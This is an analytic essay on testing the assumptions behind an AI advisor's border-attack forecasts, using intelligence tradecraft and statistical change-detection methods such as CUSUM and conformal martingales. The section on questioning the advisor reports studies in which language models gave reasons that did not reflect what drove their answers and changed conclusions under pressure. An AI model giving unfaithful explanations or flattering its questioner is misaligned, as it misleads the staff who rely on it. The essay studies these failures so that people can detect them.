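Intelligence services already have techniques for most of this work, designed for human analysts. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986, and the US Army manual *ATP 2-33.4* (2020) gives step-by-step instructions. Experiments on whether the techniques improve accuracy have had mixed results. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce warn that the techniques are unlikely to help once analysts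 treat them as boxes to check.

### The forecast and the assumptions it needs

Suppose an AI advisor puts the chance of a large attack across a river border at 1 in 1,000 on any given night. When the staff asks why, it answers that the opponent earns too much from cross-border trade to risk a war, its army cannot get heavy vehicles over the river, and the troops now near the bank are there for a yearly exercise.

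The staff should first define what the forecast covers. "Large attack" needs a size and a place, or people will argue afterwards about whether the forecast failed. The question may also contain an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as a badly posed question because it assumes that the weapons exist. Similarly, a staff that asks its advisor when the exercise will end has already assumed that it is an exercise, and a language model may well answer without challenging that assumption.

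The next step is the key assumptions check. In the Army's version, analysts set out their current line of thinking and the evidence they accept as true. They ask why each assumption must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. They keep only the assumptions the conclusion needs, and write down what information would make them give up each one.

An analyst who does this check alone tends to list things that nobody doubts, because the risky assumptions look like facts. The Army tells analysts to do it in a group for that reason. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the checklist near the end of Heuer's book, directs analysts to beliefs about what is in another country's national interest and how that country usually does things. In the river case, the belief about trade is the obvious one to check.

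The wording of an assumption also matters. In 1973, a staff that had written down only "Egypt lacks the aircraft" could have checked that line every week and found nothing wrong. So the river staff should write "the opponent will not attack unless it can get heavy vehicles across", and then ask separately whether the opponent lacks the means to do that and whether it would wait until it had them. An opponent that wants to hold a strip of the bank for two days and then negotiate might not need heavy vehicles.

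The staff learns something useful if nobody can say what would make them abandon an assumption. Israel's belief that Hamas wanted calm was one such assumption.

### Rival accounts of the opponent

The tradecraft standards described in War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* call for at least one plausible alternative to every major conclusion, together with indicators that the alternative is becoming more likely. One alternative is rarely enough, because people who need only one tend to write the opposite of the forecast, which is easy to dismiss. For the river, the staff might list three explanations: the opponent is exercising, preparing to attack, or afraid of being attacked. A frightened opponent and an aggressive one do many of the same things, so a staff that leaves out fear will misread some of the evidence.

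At this stage, these accounts only have to be possible. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) contrasts the attention to possibilities that warning requires with analysts' usual habit of settling on the most likely outcome and sticking to it. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* distinguishes hypotheses that evidence has disproved from those that merely lack evidence. The hypothesis that an adversary is being deceptive usually belongs to the second group, because a well-run deception leaves little evidence. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence had reported no indication of a test in the near term. Heuer argues that analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any indication if India was hiding its preparations.

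"What if" analysis is a good way to write the more alarming accounts. The staff assumes that the attack happened this morning and works backwards, setting out what must have happened at each stage. If vehicles crossed the river, bridging units must have reached the bank, so they must have left their depot some nights earlier and used one of a few roads. Each of these steps is a possible indicator, and the staff can identify them without arguing about how likely the attack is.

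The exercise fails if people imagine too small an event, as Halevi did in the early hours of 7 October. A better starting point would have been the largest attack that Hamas had the men and equipment for, which is roughly what Jericho Wall described. The Army manual warns against wasting time on inconceivable events, but what a staff finds inconceivable depends on the model it is trying to check. It is safer to rule out an event because the opponent physically can't carry it out than because the opponent supposedly doesn't want to.

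A devil's advocate takes the assumption that looks easiest to challenge and builds the best case against it, using evidence the staff has discounted and, if possible, new evidence. According to the Army, the staff may then start again, do more research, or keep its judgement with more confidence. The last outcome is risky because a half-hearted advocate loses the argument and leaves the staff feeling that it has tested its view. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes raised confidence in the favoured answer. The advocate therefore needs time and access to the raw reports, and should have to produce something the staff can check, such as an indicator the staff had not listed.

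### Indicators that separate the accounts

Most of the evidence a staff sees fits several hypotheses about the adversary. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but learn little about which illness it is. He calls evidence diagnostic when it changes the relative likelihood of the hypotheses, and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is largely a procedure for finding diagnostic evidence.

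The analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The evidence should include assumptions and things that should have happened but haven't. She works along each row, marking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis, and removes rows that fit them all equally well. Then she works down the columns to see which hypothesis the evidence contradicts least. In Heuer's made-up example, about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, Saddam Hussein's public statement that he would not retaliate doesn't help her choose between the hypotheses, because he might have made it either way. An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents is useful evidence, because it is more likely if he was planning something.

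Heuer suggests that analysts sometimes replace the marks with numbers by asking, for each cell, how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Dividing one hypothesis's probability by another's, for the same piece of evidence, gives a likelihood ratio. Here is a matrix for the river, with invented numbers.

| Sign | If exercising | If preparing to attack | If afraid of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
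| Troops leave barracks | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Radio networks switch on | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Obstacles go up on the opponent's own bank | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| Bridging equipment moves up at night | 2% | 40% | 2% |

The first two signs are the ones a staff is most likely to notice, but together they multiply the odds of an attack rather than an exercise by only about 1.1. Seeing bridging equipment multiplies those odds by 20. Not seeing it is only mildly reassuring, because an opponent preparing to attack would hide it more often than not. Obstacles on the far bank help to distinguish a frightened opponent from an aggressive one, which neither troops nor radios can do.

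The Army's instructions for indicator lists tell analysts to pick the most likely hypothesis by the number of indicators that have changed. This is a weak rule, since troops and radios together would count for twice as much as bridging equipment. Heuer is more careful with ACH. He treats a count of contradictions as a rough first ranking and insists that the analyst make the final judgment rather than leave it to the matrix. But a count still leaves out the base rate. If exercises happen every year and attacks once in a generation, an attack can fit the evidence slightly better than an exercise and still be much less likely.

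The matrix is still subjective, even with numbers in it. Artner and colleagues mention the criticism that ACH rests a very large number of judgements on unstated assumptions, and each of the twelve figures above is such a judgement. But a figure is easier to dispute than a general feeling that the situation looks normal. A colleague can challenge the 2% for bridging equipment, for example, by finding out how often it has moved at night in earlier exercises.

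Somebody must also be watching for each indicator, with a sensor or source that can detect it. The US Army's red-teaming manual, *RT Handbook v6*, suggests keeping two lists for each hypothesis, one of signs that it is coming true and one of signs that it is not. The manual also cautions that an opponent may have planted some of the information analysts used to build the list. Heuer would add a note to each cell on how easily the opponent could hide or fake the evidence. For example, switching on radios takes almost no effort, while moving a bridging battalion uses fuel and road space, and other people may see it.

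### Deciding in advance what each result will mean

Before any signs appear, the staff writes down how far each one would move its estimate, and how far the estimate would move if the sign had not appeared by a certain date. Heuer's reason is that an analyst who has said in advance what would change her mind will find it harder to explain that evidence away later.

The staff should also write down what would refute the innocent explanations. If it believes that the troops at the river are on exercise, it should record when it expects the exercise to end, which units should take part and what they should do afterwards, so that events can prove the explanation wrong. If the troops stay a week past the announced end, the staff may still find a good reason, but it has to record that reason as a new assumption. After several such entries, it can see how many separate assumptions it has added to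 keep its adversary model.

A page like this goes out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency notes that an analyst who works on one subject for a long time may miss the significance of small changes, and it recommends indicators as a remedy. At each review, the staff should compare the opponent with the baseline from the day it wrote the page, because a comparison with last month will hide slow change. The time between reviews should also be shorter than the time the opponent needs to prepare. If bridging units need three weeks to reach the river, a quarterly review is too infrequent. In 2023, V's superiors put off discussing V's findings until after the holidays, although Jericho Wall called for an attack on a holiday or sabbath. One way to enforce the review date is to have the forecast expire that day, so that the staff works from its fallback until someone renews the page.

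### Getting the same material from an AI advisor

A language model can fill in much of this page in minutes. *Before the Action* (2026) has models generate hypotheses using written routines for several of the techniques, including an ACH matrix, an assumptions check and a search for the evidence that best discriminates between explanations, with a single-pass answer as the baseline. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) compares two ways of asking a model for rival explanations of possible terrorist activity in ten documents. In one, the model develops the explanations freely, and in the other it follows set steps and produces intermediate results. Set steps suit a staff better because people can inspect the intermediate results and find where they disagree. However, the study scores models partly on whether their hypotheses match an answer key, and finding the expected plot is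 a different skill from thinking of an attack that nobody has planned for.

People should write their own rival accounts before they read the AI's, or they will probably just edit its list. *GroundWork* (2026) demonstrates a tool that follows this order. In its intelligence scenario, an analyst writes two competing five-year judgements, then uses a language model to help check both against a collection of documents.

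After that, the staff can question the advisor in separate sessions, so that one answer does not shape the next. In one, it asks for the forecast and the assumptions the forecast depends on. In another, it tells the model that the opponent attacked across the river this morning, and asks how the opponent prepared and what an observer would have seen in the previous month. In the rest, it describes one account at a time and asks how probable each sign would be if that account were true, without revealing which account the staff favours. A statistical forecaster cannot answer such questions in words, so its developers have to supply the assumptions: which inputs it uses, which years of data its training covered, and which of the opponent's actions it can predict.

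A language model generates an explanation for a forecast the same way it generates any other text, so the reasons it gives may not be what produced the forecast. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave two models, both now old, sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even where it was wrong, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. The wording of a request can have a similar influence. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models and found that those most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pushed in one direction. If a colonel asks for confirmation that the border is quiet, the model may give it and support it with sensible reasons about trade and rivers.

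Testing the advisor's stated reasons is safer than accepting them. If the advisor attributes its forecast to cross-border trade, the staff can change only that fact in the briefing, saying that trade stopped last month, and ask again in several fresh sessions, because answers vary from run to run. If the forecast hardly moves, trade was probably not driving it. The staff should also change details the advisor did not mention, such as the order of the documents or the opponent's name. If the estimate rises tenfold when an invented country replaces the real one, the forecast depends heavily on what the model learned about the real country in training, and the staff should add to its list the assumption that the country still behaves that way.

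### Five signs on one night

The arithmetic for combining signs is short, and it gives answers that few people would guess. All the numbers here are invented. The base rate is one attack in 1,000 nights. There are five signs, such as radios switching on and leave being cancelled, and each appears on 90% of attack nights and 30% of quiet ones. The likelihood ratio of each sign is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. To update, the staff multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

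odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of an attack start at 1 to 999. One sign makes them 3 to 999, a probability of 3/1,002, or about 0.3%. If the signs are independent, meaning that on either kind of night, seeing one doesn't make the others more likely, five of them multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243. The odds become 243 to 999, a probability of 243/1,242, or about 20%.

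Out of 10,000 hypothetical nights, ten bring attacks. Each sign appears on nine of those nights and on about 3,000 quiet ones, so a single sign is weak evidence of an attack. All five appear together on about six attack nights and 24 quiet ones. When they do, the chance of an attack is about one in five, nearly 200 times the chance on an average night, and that may be enough to act on.

An officer who judges each sign alone, finds it harmless and forgets it before the next one arrives will never put the probability above 0.3%. Each judgement is right, but the officer misses the rise from 0.3% to 20%. A sign's absence is also evidence. If four signs appear and nobody has been able to look for the fifth, the probability is 7.5%. If someone has looked for the fifth and not found it, the probability falls to about 1.1%.

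But the 20% depends on the signs being independent, and real signs often share a cause. Suppose the opponent holds drills on some quiet nights, and each sign is as likely on a drill night as on an attack night. The signs are rarer on the other quiet nights, so each still appears on 30% of quiet nights overall.

| How the signs are related | Likelihood ratio of all five | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
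| Independent | 243 | 20% |
| One quiet night in ten is a drill | 9.9 | 1.0% |
| One quiet night in four is a drill | 4.0 | 0.4% |
| All five always appear together | 3 | 0.3% |

With drills on a quarter of quiet nights, five signs are barely stronger evidence of an attack than one. They show that there is either an attack or a drill, but the staff can't tell which. A sixth sign of the same sort would add nothing. But if bridging equipment moves up on 40% of attack nights and 2% of quiet ones, whether or not there is a drill, seeing it raises the probability of an attack from 0.4% to about 7%. Signs can also be related on attack nights, which makes seeing all five stronger evidence of an attack. The effect is small here because all five can appear on at most 90% of attack nights, compared with 59% if they were independent.

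The dependence between the signs that matters most occurs on quiet nights, which are plentiful, so a staff can check for it without waiting for an attack. If the signs were independent, all five would appear together on about one quiet night in 400. If a quarter of quiet nights were drills, all five would appear together about once a week. A few months of records would be enough to distinguish the two cases. The officers in 2023 who said that SIM cards came on every few weeks were using this kind of information, but only about one sign. They needed to know how often that sign had coincided with the others.

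The 90% figure is harder to check because nobody has a record of many attacks by the same opponent. Small errors in it also compound with each sign. If the opponent hides its preparations well enough that each sign appears on only 60% of attack nights, seeing all five independent signs means the chance of an attack is about 3% instead of 20%.

### When some quiet nights were cancelled attacks

On some of the quiet nights in the record, the opponent may have prepared an attack and called it off, as Hamas may have done in 2022 and early 2023. In the example of 10,000 nights with independent signs, suppose captured papers show that 17 of the quiet nights were cancelled attacks. If the signs come from the preparations, all five would have appeared on about ten of those 17 nights. The staff would then have 27 nights of preparation, and all five signs would have appeared on only about 14 nights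 without preparation, rather than the 24 it had counted before.

The likelihood ratio for all five signs together, which now compares preparation with no preparation, rises from 243 to about 410. The ratio for a single sign hardly changes, because ten or fifteen nights make almost no difference among 3,000. When all five signs appear, the probability that the opponent has prepared an attack is about 53%.

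The probability that an attack follows is still 20%, because relabelling old nights does not add any attacks. But the staff can now see that the 20% is the product of a 53% chance that the opponent is ready to attack and a 37% chance that it will go ahead if it is ready. The 37% is based on the opponent's past decisions, and the opponent can change its policy in an afternoon. If it stops cancelling attacks, the chance of an attack after five signs rises from 20% to 53%.

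Relabelling is also an easy way to cheat. Anyone who likes an indicator can call each of its false alarms a cancelled attack, so that it never appears to fail. The staff should change a label only on evidence that does not come from the signs, such as captured orders or a prisoner's account. They should keep the old label beside the new one and calculate the ratio with each.

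## Watching the model's prediction errors with statistical tests

A staff has no long record of wars with the same opponent against which to test a forecast of war. Quiet nights are likely even after a shift, as in the raid example, so only an attack would count strongly against the advisor.

The staff has to test the adversary model on things the opponent does often. An advisor that can forecast a war should also be able to forecast whether the opponent will shadow next week's patrol, how long an exercise will last, and whether a provocation will bring a protest or a warning shot. These forecasts can be checked within days, and a few dozen of them make a usable record.

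These tests only work if a change in the opponent's thinking about war also changes its routine behavior. That is plausible when the same commanders decide both, or when preparing for war takes up the ships that normally respond to patrols. The tests fail when a small circle plans the war and everyone else carries on as before, as most of Hamas's force did in 2023. So a run of unexpected errors is stronger evidence that the opponent's thinking has changed than a run of accurate forecasts is that it hasn't.

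### From forecasts to a stream of errors

The staff writes down each forecast before the event, with its probability, the date by which the answer should be known, and the rule for deciding what happened. It also records which version of the advisor made the forecast, because an update to the language model may change the errors even though the opponent has done nothing new.

The simplest record is a list of hits and misses, but it leaves a lot out. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that keeps succeeding at the same rate while the lighting, objects and background all change. An observer who sees only successes and failures can't tell that anything changed. Similarly, if an opponent still shadows every patrol but now sends the ship from a different port, a record of "shadowed" and "not shadowed" will look the same as before. The staff therefore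 has to decide in advance which details matter enough to forecast.

When the advisor gives probabilities, the staff also needs a rival forecast to compare them with, because events can become harder to predict for everyone. Let *p* be the advisor's probability for an event and *q* the probability it would have if the opponent had shifted in some particular way. Each outcome then gives a step:

ln(*q* / *p*) if the event happens, and ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)) if it does not.

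Each step is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so adding steps is the same as multiplying ratios. A step above zero is evidence for the rival. An easy way to build the rival is to multiply the advisor's odds by a fixed number. Multiplying by six turns a 10% forecast into 40% and a 30% forecast into 72%, so the staff can combine easy and hard forecasts in the same record.

### The cumulative sum test

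The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up these steps and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the theory that has grown up around it. If ℓ*ₙ* is the step for observation *n* and *W* is the running sum, then

*Wₙ* = max(0, *Wₙ*₋₁ + ℓ*ₙ*), starting from *W*₀ = 0,

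and the alarm sounds when *W* reaches a threshold *b*. While the model fits, the steps are negative on average and the sum stays near zero. After the shift, they are positive on average and the sum climbs. Returning to zero stops a long run of good forecasts from building up credit that new errors would have to use up first.

Suppose an advisor predicts the adversary's most likely response to each patrol and is wrong 10% of the time. The staff wants to know if that rises to 40%. Each miss adds ln(0.4 / 0.1) = +1.386 to a running total, and each hit adds ln(0.6 / 0.9) = −0.405. The threshold is ln 100, or 4.605.

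| Patrol | Forecast | Step | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miss | +1.386 | 1.386 |
| 2 | Hit | −0.405 | 0.981 |
| 3 | Hit | −0.405 | 0.575 |
| 4 | Hit | −0.405 | 0.170 |
| 5 | Hit | −0.405 | 0 (instead of −0.236) |
| 6 | Miss | +1.386 | 1.386 |
| 7 | Miss | +1.386 | 2.773 |
| 8 | Hit | −0.405 | 2.367 |
| 9 | Miss | +1.386 | 3.753 |
| 10 | Miss | +1.386 | 5.140: alarm |

The miss on patrol 1 has no lasting effect because four hits cancel it. Three misses in a row raise the sum from zero to 4.159, just short of the alarm threshold, and a fourth triggers the alarm.

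After the shift, the average step is 0.4 × 1.386 − 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.311. Statisticians call this number the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old, written *D*. It measures how much evidence one observation supplies on average. Dividing the threshold by it gives the approximate delay:

expected delay ≈ *b* / *D* = 4.605 / 0.311 ≈ 15 observations.

The threshold also limits false alarms. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) proves that a threshold of ln γ gives an average of at least γ observations between false alarms, which is at least 100 in the patrol example. As false alarms become rarer, no other test can beat a delay of ln γ / *D* by more than a negligible fraction. Detecting a shift much sooner at the same rate of false alarms therefore requires observations that carry more evidence. For example, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination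 Onset* (2026) applies the formula to text from a language model, measuring 33 features of each token (a word or part of a word). Each token supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, eleven times as much as a patrol, so the minimum delay is 1.3 tokens.

The "at least 100" figure can be far below the true average. In the patrol example, adding up the probabilities of all the paths the sum can take gives an average of about 860 patrols between false alarms and a delay of 14 patrols. A staff that could accept a false alarm about every 90 patrols could lower the threshold to 2.77, which two misses in a row would reach, and cut the delay to between seven and eight patrols. The real figures are worth calculating or simulating before a staff chooses a threshold.

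Fifteen observations may still be too many, since at one patrol a week they take more than three months to collect. The staff could cut the delay to about five weeks by using three unrelated kinds of weekly forecast, each as informative as the patrols, and adding all the steps into one sum. Running a separate test on each kind of forecast would cause more false alarms. Twenty separate tests like this one would together produce a false alarm about every 43 rounds.

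The test also depends on a rough guess about what the shift will look like. In the patrol example, the average step is positive only if the miss rate exceeds about 23%, so if the rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the sum still tends to drift back to zero and the alarm may take a very long time. An opponent who knows the rule can exploit this by changing only slightly. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that the delay can then grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm.

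A test that watches for an increase will also miss a decrease. If the staff in 2023 had used a sum to look for more violence at the Gaza fence, the quiet Friday of 6 October would have lowered it. They would have needed a second sum to look for less violence. Suppose the model gave a 90% chance of a riot each Friday, and the rival account gave 40%. One quiet Friday would have added ln(0.6 / 0.1) = 1.79 to the second sum, well short of the threshold of 4.605. Hamas attacked the next morning. No sensible threshold would have been low enough for that one Friday to reach it, but an analyst could have considered it alongside the other signs.

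### A filter over hidden regimes

CUSUM compares two patterns of behaviour and gives an alarm. A Bayesian filter can compare several, and it gives the probability of each. The staff lists the possible regimes and estimates how likely the opponent is to move from one to another between observations. It also estimates how likely each outcome is in each regime. After every outcome, it updates its belief in two steps:

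predicted(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *r*) × old belief(*r*), summed over all regimes *r*

new belief(*s*) = P(outcome | *s*) × predicted(*s*) / *Z*

P(*s* | *r*) is the chance of moving from regime *r* to regime *s*, and *Z* is the number that makes the new beliefs add up to 1. The first line allows for a shift since the last observation, and the second is the ordinary Bayesian update.

In the patrol example, suppose the staff sees a 5% chance that the opponent has already shifted to the regime with 40% misses, and a 1% chance of a shift between one patrol and the next. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the opponent never shifts back. Before the next patrol, the chance of a new shift raises the probability that the opponent has shifted to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%. A miss multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 20%. A hit on the following patrol lowers it to 15%, and two more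 misses raise it to 43% and then 76%.

A commander may find "76% likely to have shifted" more useful than a sum of 3.753. But the 76% depends on the assumed 1% chance of a shift, for which there is seldom much evidence, so the staff should try other values. It also depends on the list of regimes. If the opponent does something that none of the regimes allows for, the filter still divides all the probability among them and may assign nearly all of it to the one that fits least badly. *Z* gives some warning of this, because it is the probability that the whole list assigned to what happened. If *Z* is repeatedly much lower than it should be for a list that fits, the list is probably incomplete.

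Many reports about an opponent are in words, and nobody has a formula for the probability of a particular speech or diplomatic cable in each regime. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, uses a language model for this part. The model reads the evidence and returns a probability *q*(*s*) for each regime on a fixed list, and the filter combines these with its own prediction:

new belief(*s*) = *q*(*s*)^η × predicted(*s*) / *Z*

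The exponent η, between 0 and 1, sets how far to trust the language model. At 0 the language model has no effect on the filter, and at 1 the filter uses its probabilities unchanged. If those probabilities make a shift four times as likely as no shift, an η of 0.5 reduces that to twice as likely. The language model doesn't choose actions, and its written reasons go into a log for reviewers but don't affect the calculation.

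Dixon tried the method on American share prices from 2021 to 2025, with four market regimes: risk-on, neutral, risk-off and crisis. Neutral was the most probable regime 84% of the time. The probabilities of risk-off and crisis rose during the tariff shock of March and April 2025, and the probability of crisis rose again when Israel and Iran fought that June. This is reasonable behaviour, but weak evidence that the probabilities were right. Dixon assigned the "true" regimes by a rule of thumb and doesn't treat them as ground truth. The paper defines a Brier score for checking the probabilities, but its results don't include one. And a language model in 2026 may well have learned from its training text how the crises of 2025 turned out.

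Using the formula on an opponent can also count the rarity of shifts repeatedly. A Bayesian update needs the probability of the evidence given the regime, but the language model supplies the probability of the regime given the evidence, which already includes its estimate of how rare shifts are. Suppose it outputs "95% no shift" for an uneventful report simply because shifts are rare. With η at 1, the filter multiplies the odds against a shift by 19. If the next day's report is just as uneventful, the filter does so again, and after a week the belief is extreme although nobody has learned anything. A small η slows this down but doesn't prevent it. It is better to ask the model for the probability of the report under each account of the opponent, as with the indicators, and use those probabilities in the ordinary update.

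### Betting that something has changed

CUSUM and the filter both require the staff to describe the new behaviour in advance, but a conformal test martingale needs only past errors and a way to rank them. A martingale is a gambler's fortune in a fair game, which on average stays the same. In this test, an imaginary gambler bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The game is fair if the claim is true, so if the fortune grows large, the claim is probably false.

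First the staff gives each forecast an error score. One good choice is −ln of the probability that the advisor gave to what actually happened, which is larger the more surprising the outcome was. It then ranks each new score against the past ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, define the resulting conformal p-value, for a new score *v* and *n* past scores, as

*p* = (number of past scores above *v* + *u* × number of scores equal to *v*) / (*n* + 1)

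The new error counts as equal to itself, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 4 of 99 past errors are larger than the new one, none equals it, and *u* is 0.5, then *p* is 0.045. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the errors have grown, small values of *p* turn up too often.

The gambler starts with a fortune *M* of 1. Before seeing each *p*, the gambler chooses a stake λ between −2 and 2, and the fortune then becomes

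*Mₜ* = *Mₜ*₋₁ × (1 + λ*ₜ*(½ − *pₜ*))

A positive stake is a bet on large errors. With a stake of 1, a *p* of 0.045 multiplies the fortune by 1.455, a *p* of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a *p* of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the gains and losses average out to zero, whatever stakes the gambler picks. The alarm sounds when the fortune reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the fortune ever reaches this level in a fair game is at most α. For α = 5%, the alarm level is 20, which eight consecutive *p* values of 0.045 would just reach with a stake of 1.

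A martingale test limits false alarms more strictly than CUSUM does. A CUSUM monitor that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm, and the threshold only controls how often. A martingale test with α at 5% has at least a 95% chance of never giving a false alarm, however long it runs.

### Contaminated reference data

In the standard version, each new score joins the collection that later scores are ranked against. After a shift, the collection fills up with errors from after the shift, and further errors of the same size start to look ordinary. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) plots this effect, with the evidence jumping at the shift and then fading until the new behaviour looks normal. In the extreme case where every error after the shift is larger than every error before it, the first new *p* is close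 to 0. But once half the collection is new errors, *p* averages 0.25, and if the alarm hasn't sounded by then, it may never sound.

The obvious cure is to keep the reference collection fixed, but this causes a different problem. If its errors happen to be a little smaller than usual, every later error looks a little too large, and the gambler slowly gets rich although nothing has changed. So Shaer and colleagues tax each bet, by an amount that depends on how far a sample of *n* errors could mislead. The tax is the size of the stake times

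√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

where δ is the accepted chance that the sample is even more misleading than that. With δ at 10%, the gambler can make money in the long run only if the average *p* moves from 0.5 by more than 0.17 with 50 past errors, or by more than 0.055 with 500. Shaer and colleagues find that their method beats the standard one once the collection has about 500 errors. A staff that forecasts one patrol a week would need almost ten years to collect that many, and the opponent would have to stay in one regime throughout.

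Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, get by with far fewer. They work out exactly how a fixed collection makes later ranks depend on one another, so the gambler can bet at the correct odds and needs no tax. A collection of *n* errors leaves *n* + 1 slots for a new one to fall into, from smaller than all of them to larger than all of them. If nothing has changed, the chance that error number *t* falls into slot *j* is

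(1 + number of earlier new errors in slot *j*) / (*n* + *t*)

With 20 past errors, the first new error has a 1 in 21 chance of being larger than all of them. If three of the first nine new errors are larger than all 20, the chance for the tenth is 4 in 30. That is nearly three times as high, even with no shift, because those three errors suggest that the original sample was missing some of the larger errors.

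In a test on badly corrupted photographs, the method with 20 reference images reached an 80% chance of detecting the corruption after 28 pictures. The standard martingale took 176. The taxed version did not reach 80% within 5,000, although with 50 reference images it needed only 94. Bad corruption is a large change, though, and Kuang and Xia prove that a small collection limits every method whose false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed. With 20 past examples, normally distributed errors, α at 5% and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, no such method can have more than a 38% chance of ever detecting the shift. Watching longer can't remove this limit, because observations after the shift tell the staff more about how the opponent behaves now but nothing more about how it behaved before.

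The bets described so far are also designed to detect only upward or downward shifts in the errors. Suppose the advisor forecasts the number of daily flights near a border, and the opponent becomes erratic, with far more flights than forecast on some days and far fewer on others. If the staff ranks the signed errors, the high and low ranks cancel out. In simulations of this kind, Kuang and Xia found that bets on direction almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations, while bets on spread almost always did. The staff can use one gambler for each kind of bet and average their fortunes. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, and the fortune either gambler would need to raise the alarm alone at most doubles.

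### Delay after a long quiet period

A long spell without a shift makes a martingale slower to respond. The gambler doesn't know when a shift will come, so they keep making small bets, slowly lose money, and must win it back before their fortune can reach the alarm level. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) measured this effect on the taxed version in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*. The median delay was 24 observations when the shift came at once and 216 when it came after 4,000 quiet observations. The growth was roughly linear, which suggests that two years of weekly patrols without a shift would add about five weeks to the delay.

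Their solution is to divide the starting money among many gamblers, with a new one beginning to bet at each observation and holding cash until then. The gambler who starts just after the shift has therefore lost nothing beforehand. After 4,000 observations without a shift, this method caught 90% of the simulated shifts within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the taxed version. The delay still grows with the length of the quiet period, and Liu and colleagues prove that some growth is unavoidable. A monitor with only a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm must require stronger evidence as time passes, so its delay increases with the logarithm of the quiet period.

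CUSUM avoids this because it goes back to zero, but it will raise occasional false alarms for as long as it runs. Most staffs would probably accept that. They already review their work every year, and could also restart a martingale at each review. With α at 5%, yearly restarts would produce at most one false alarm in twenty years on average.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

A standard martingale can sound an alarm over a change that does the forecasts no harm. Suppose the navy moves its patrols from winter to summer, when the opponent nearly always ignores them. The advisor's errors become smaller, and a martingale that bets on changes in both directions grows until it sounds the alarm, even though the forecasts have improved. Standard martingales can also miss harmful changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021)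 reports simulations in which only a small fraction of them detected a shift that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The paper recommends tracking the error rate and sounding the alarm only when it has risen by more than the user can tolerate.

WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, also tries to find the cause. It runs two martingales side by side. One looks only at the circumstances of each forecast, such as the season and the size of the patrol. When it detects a change, the other, which looks at the errors, starts to give more weight to past cases that resemble the new circumstances. If most patrols are now in summer, for example, the errors from earlier summers count for more. The p-value becomes

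*p* = Σ *wᵢ* × [1 if *vᵢ* is above *v*, *u* if they are equal, 0 otherwise]

with weights *wᵢ* that add up to 1 and are larger for circumstances that have become more common. In the standard version, every weight is 1/(*n* + 1).

| Circumstances martingale | Weighted error martingale | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | Quiet | New mix of circumstances, which the model can handle |
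| Detects a change | Alarm | Circumstances too unfamiliar for the model |
| Quiet | Alarm | The opponent responds differently to familiar circumstances |

The last two rows help a staff decide whether to use the remedies for unfamiliar circumstances or those for changed responses. In a test on American medical spending data, the standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm after a harmless change in the mix of patients, and WATCH did not. When the relationship itself changed, WATCH needed an average of 116 observations to detect it, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method with a comparable limit on false alarms. On bicycle-hire and superconductor data, WATCH was three to five times as fast.

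Those data sets did not involve military opponents, and "harmless" here only means that a change does not make the forecasts worse. If an opponent moves its patrol ships to a new port, the advisor may still predict their behaviour accurately, but the move could be a preparation for war. The staff should report any change the circumstances martingale detects to whoever keeps the list of indicators, even when the prediction errors look fine.

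### When observations depend on one another

The false-alarm guarantees for all these methods depend on assumptions about how observations relate to one another when nothing has changed. Basic CUSUM assumes they are independent, but an opponent's responses often aren't. Suppose an opponent goes on alert for a few days at a time, so that four patrols in a row always meet the same response. One unexpected response then produces four misses, which raise the sum from 0 to 5.545 and set off the alarm. If each block of four has a 10% chance of a surprise, a false alarm comes every 40 patrols on average, even though the formula gave a minimum of 100.

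The formula for delay is more robust to dependence in the data. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the lower limit on delay still holds for dependent data if the average step after the shift settles to a constant. So the monitor may respond about as fast as the staff expect but give far more false alarms.

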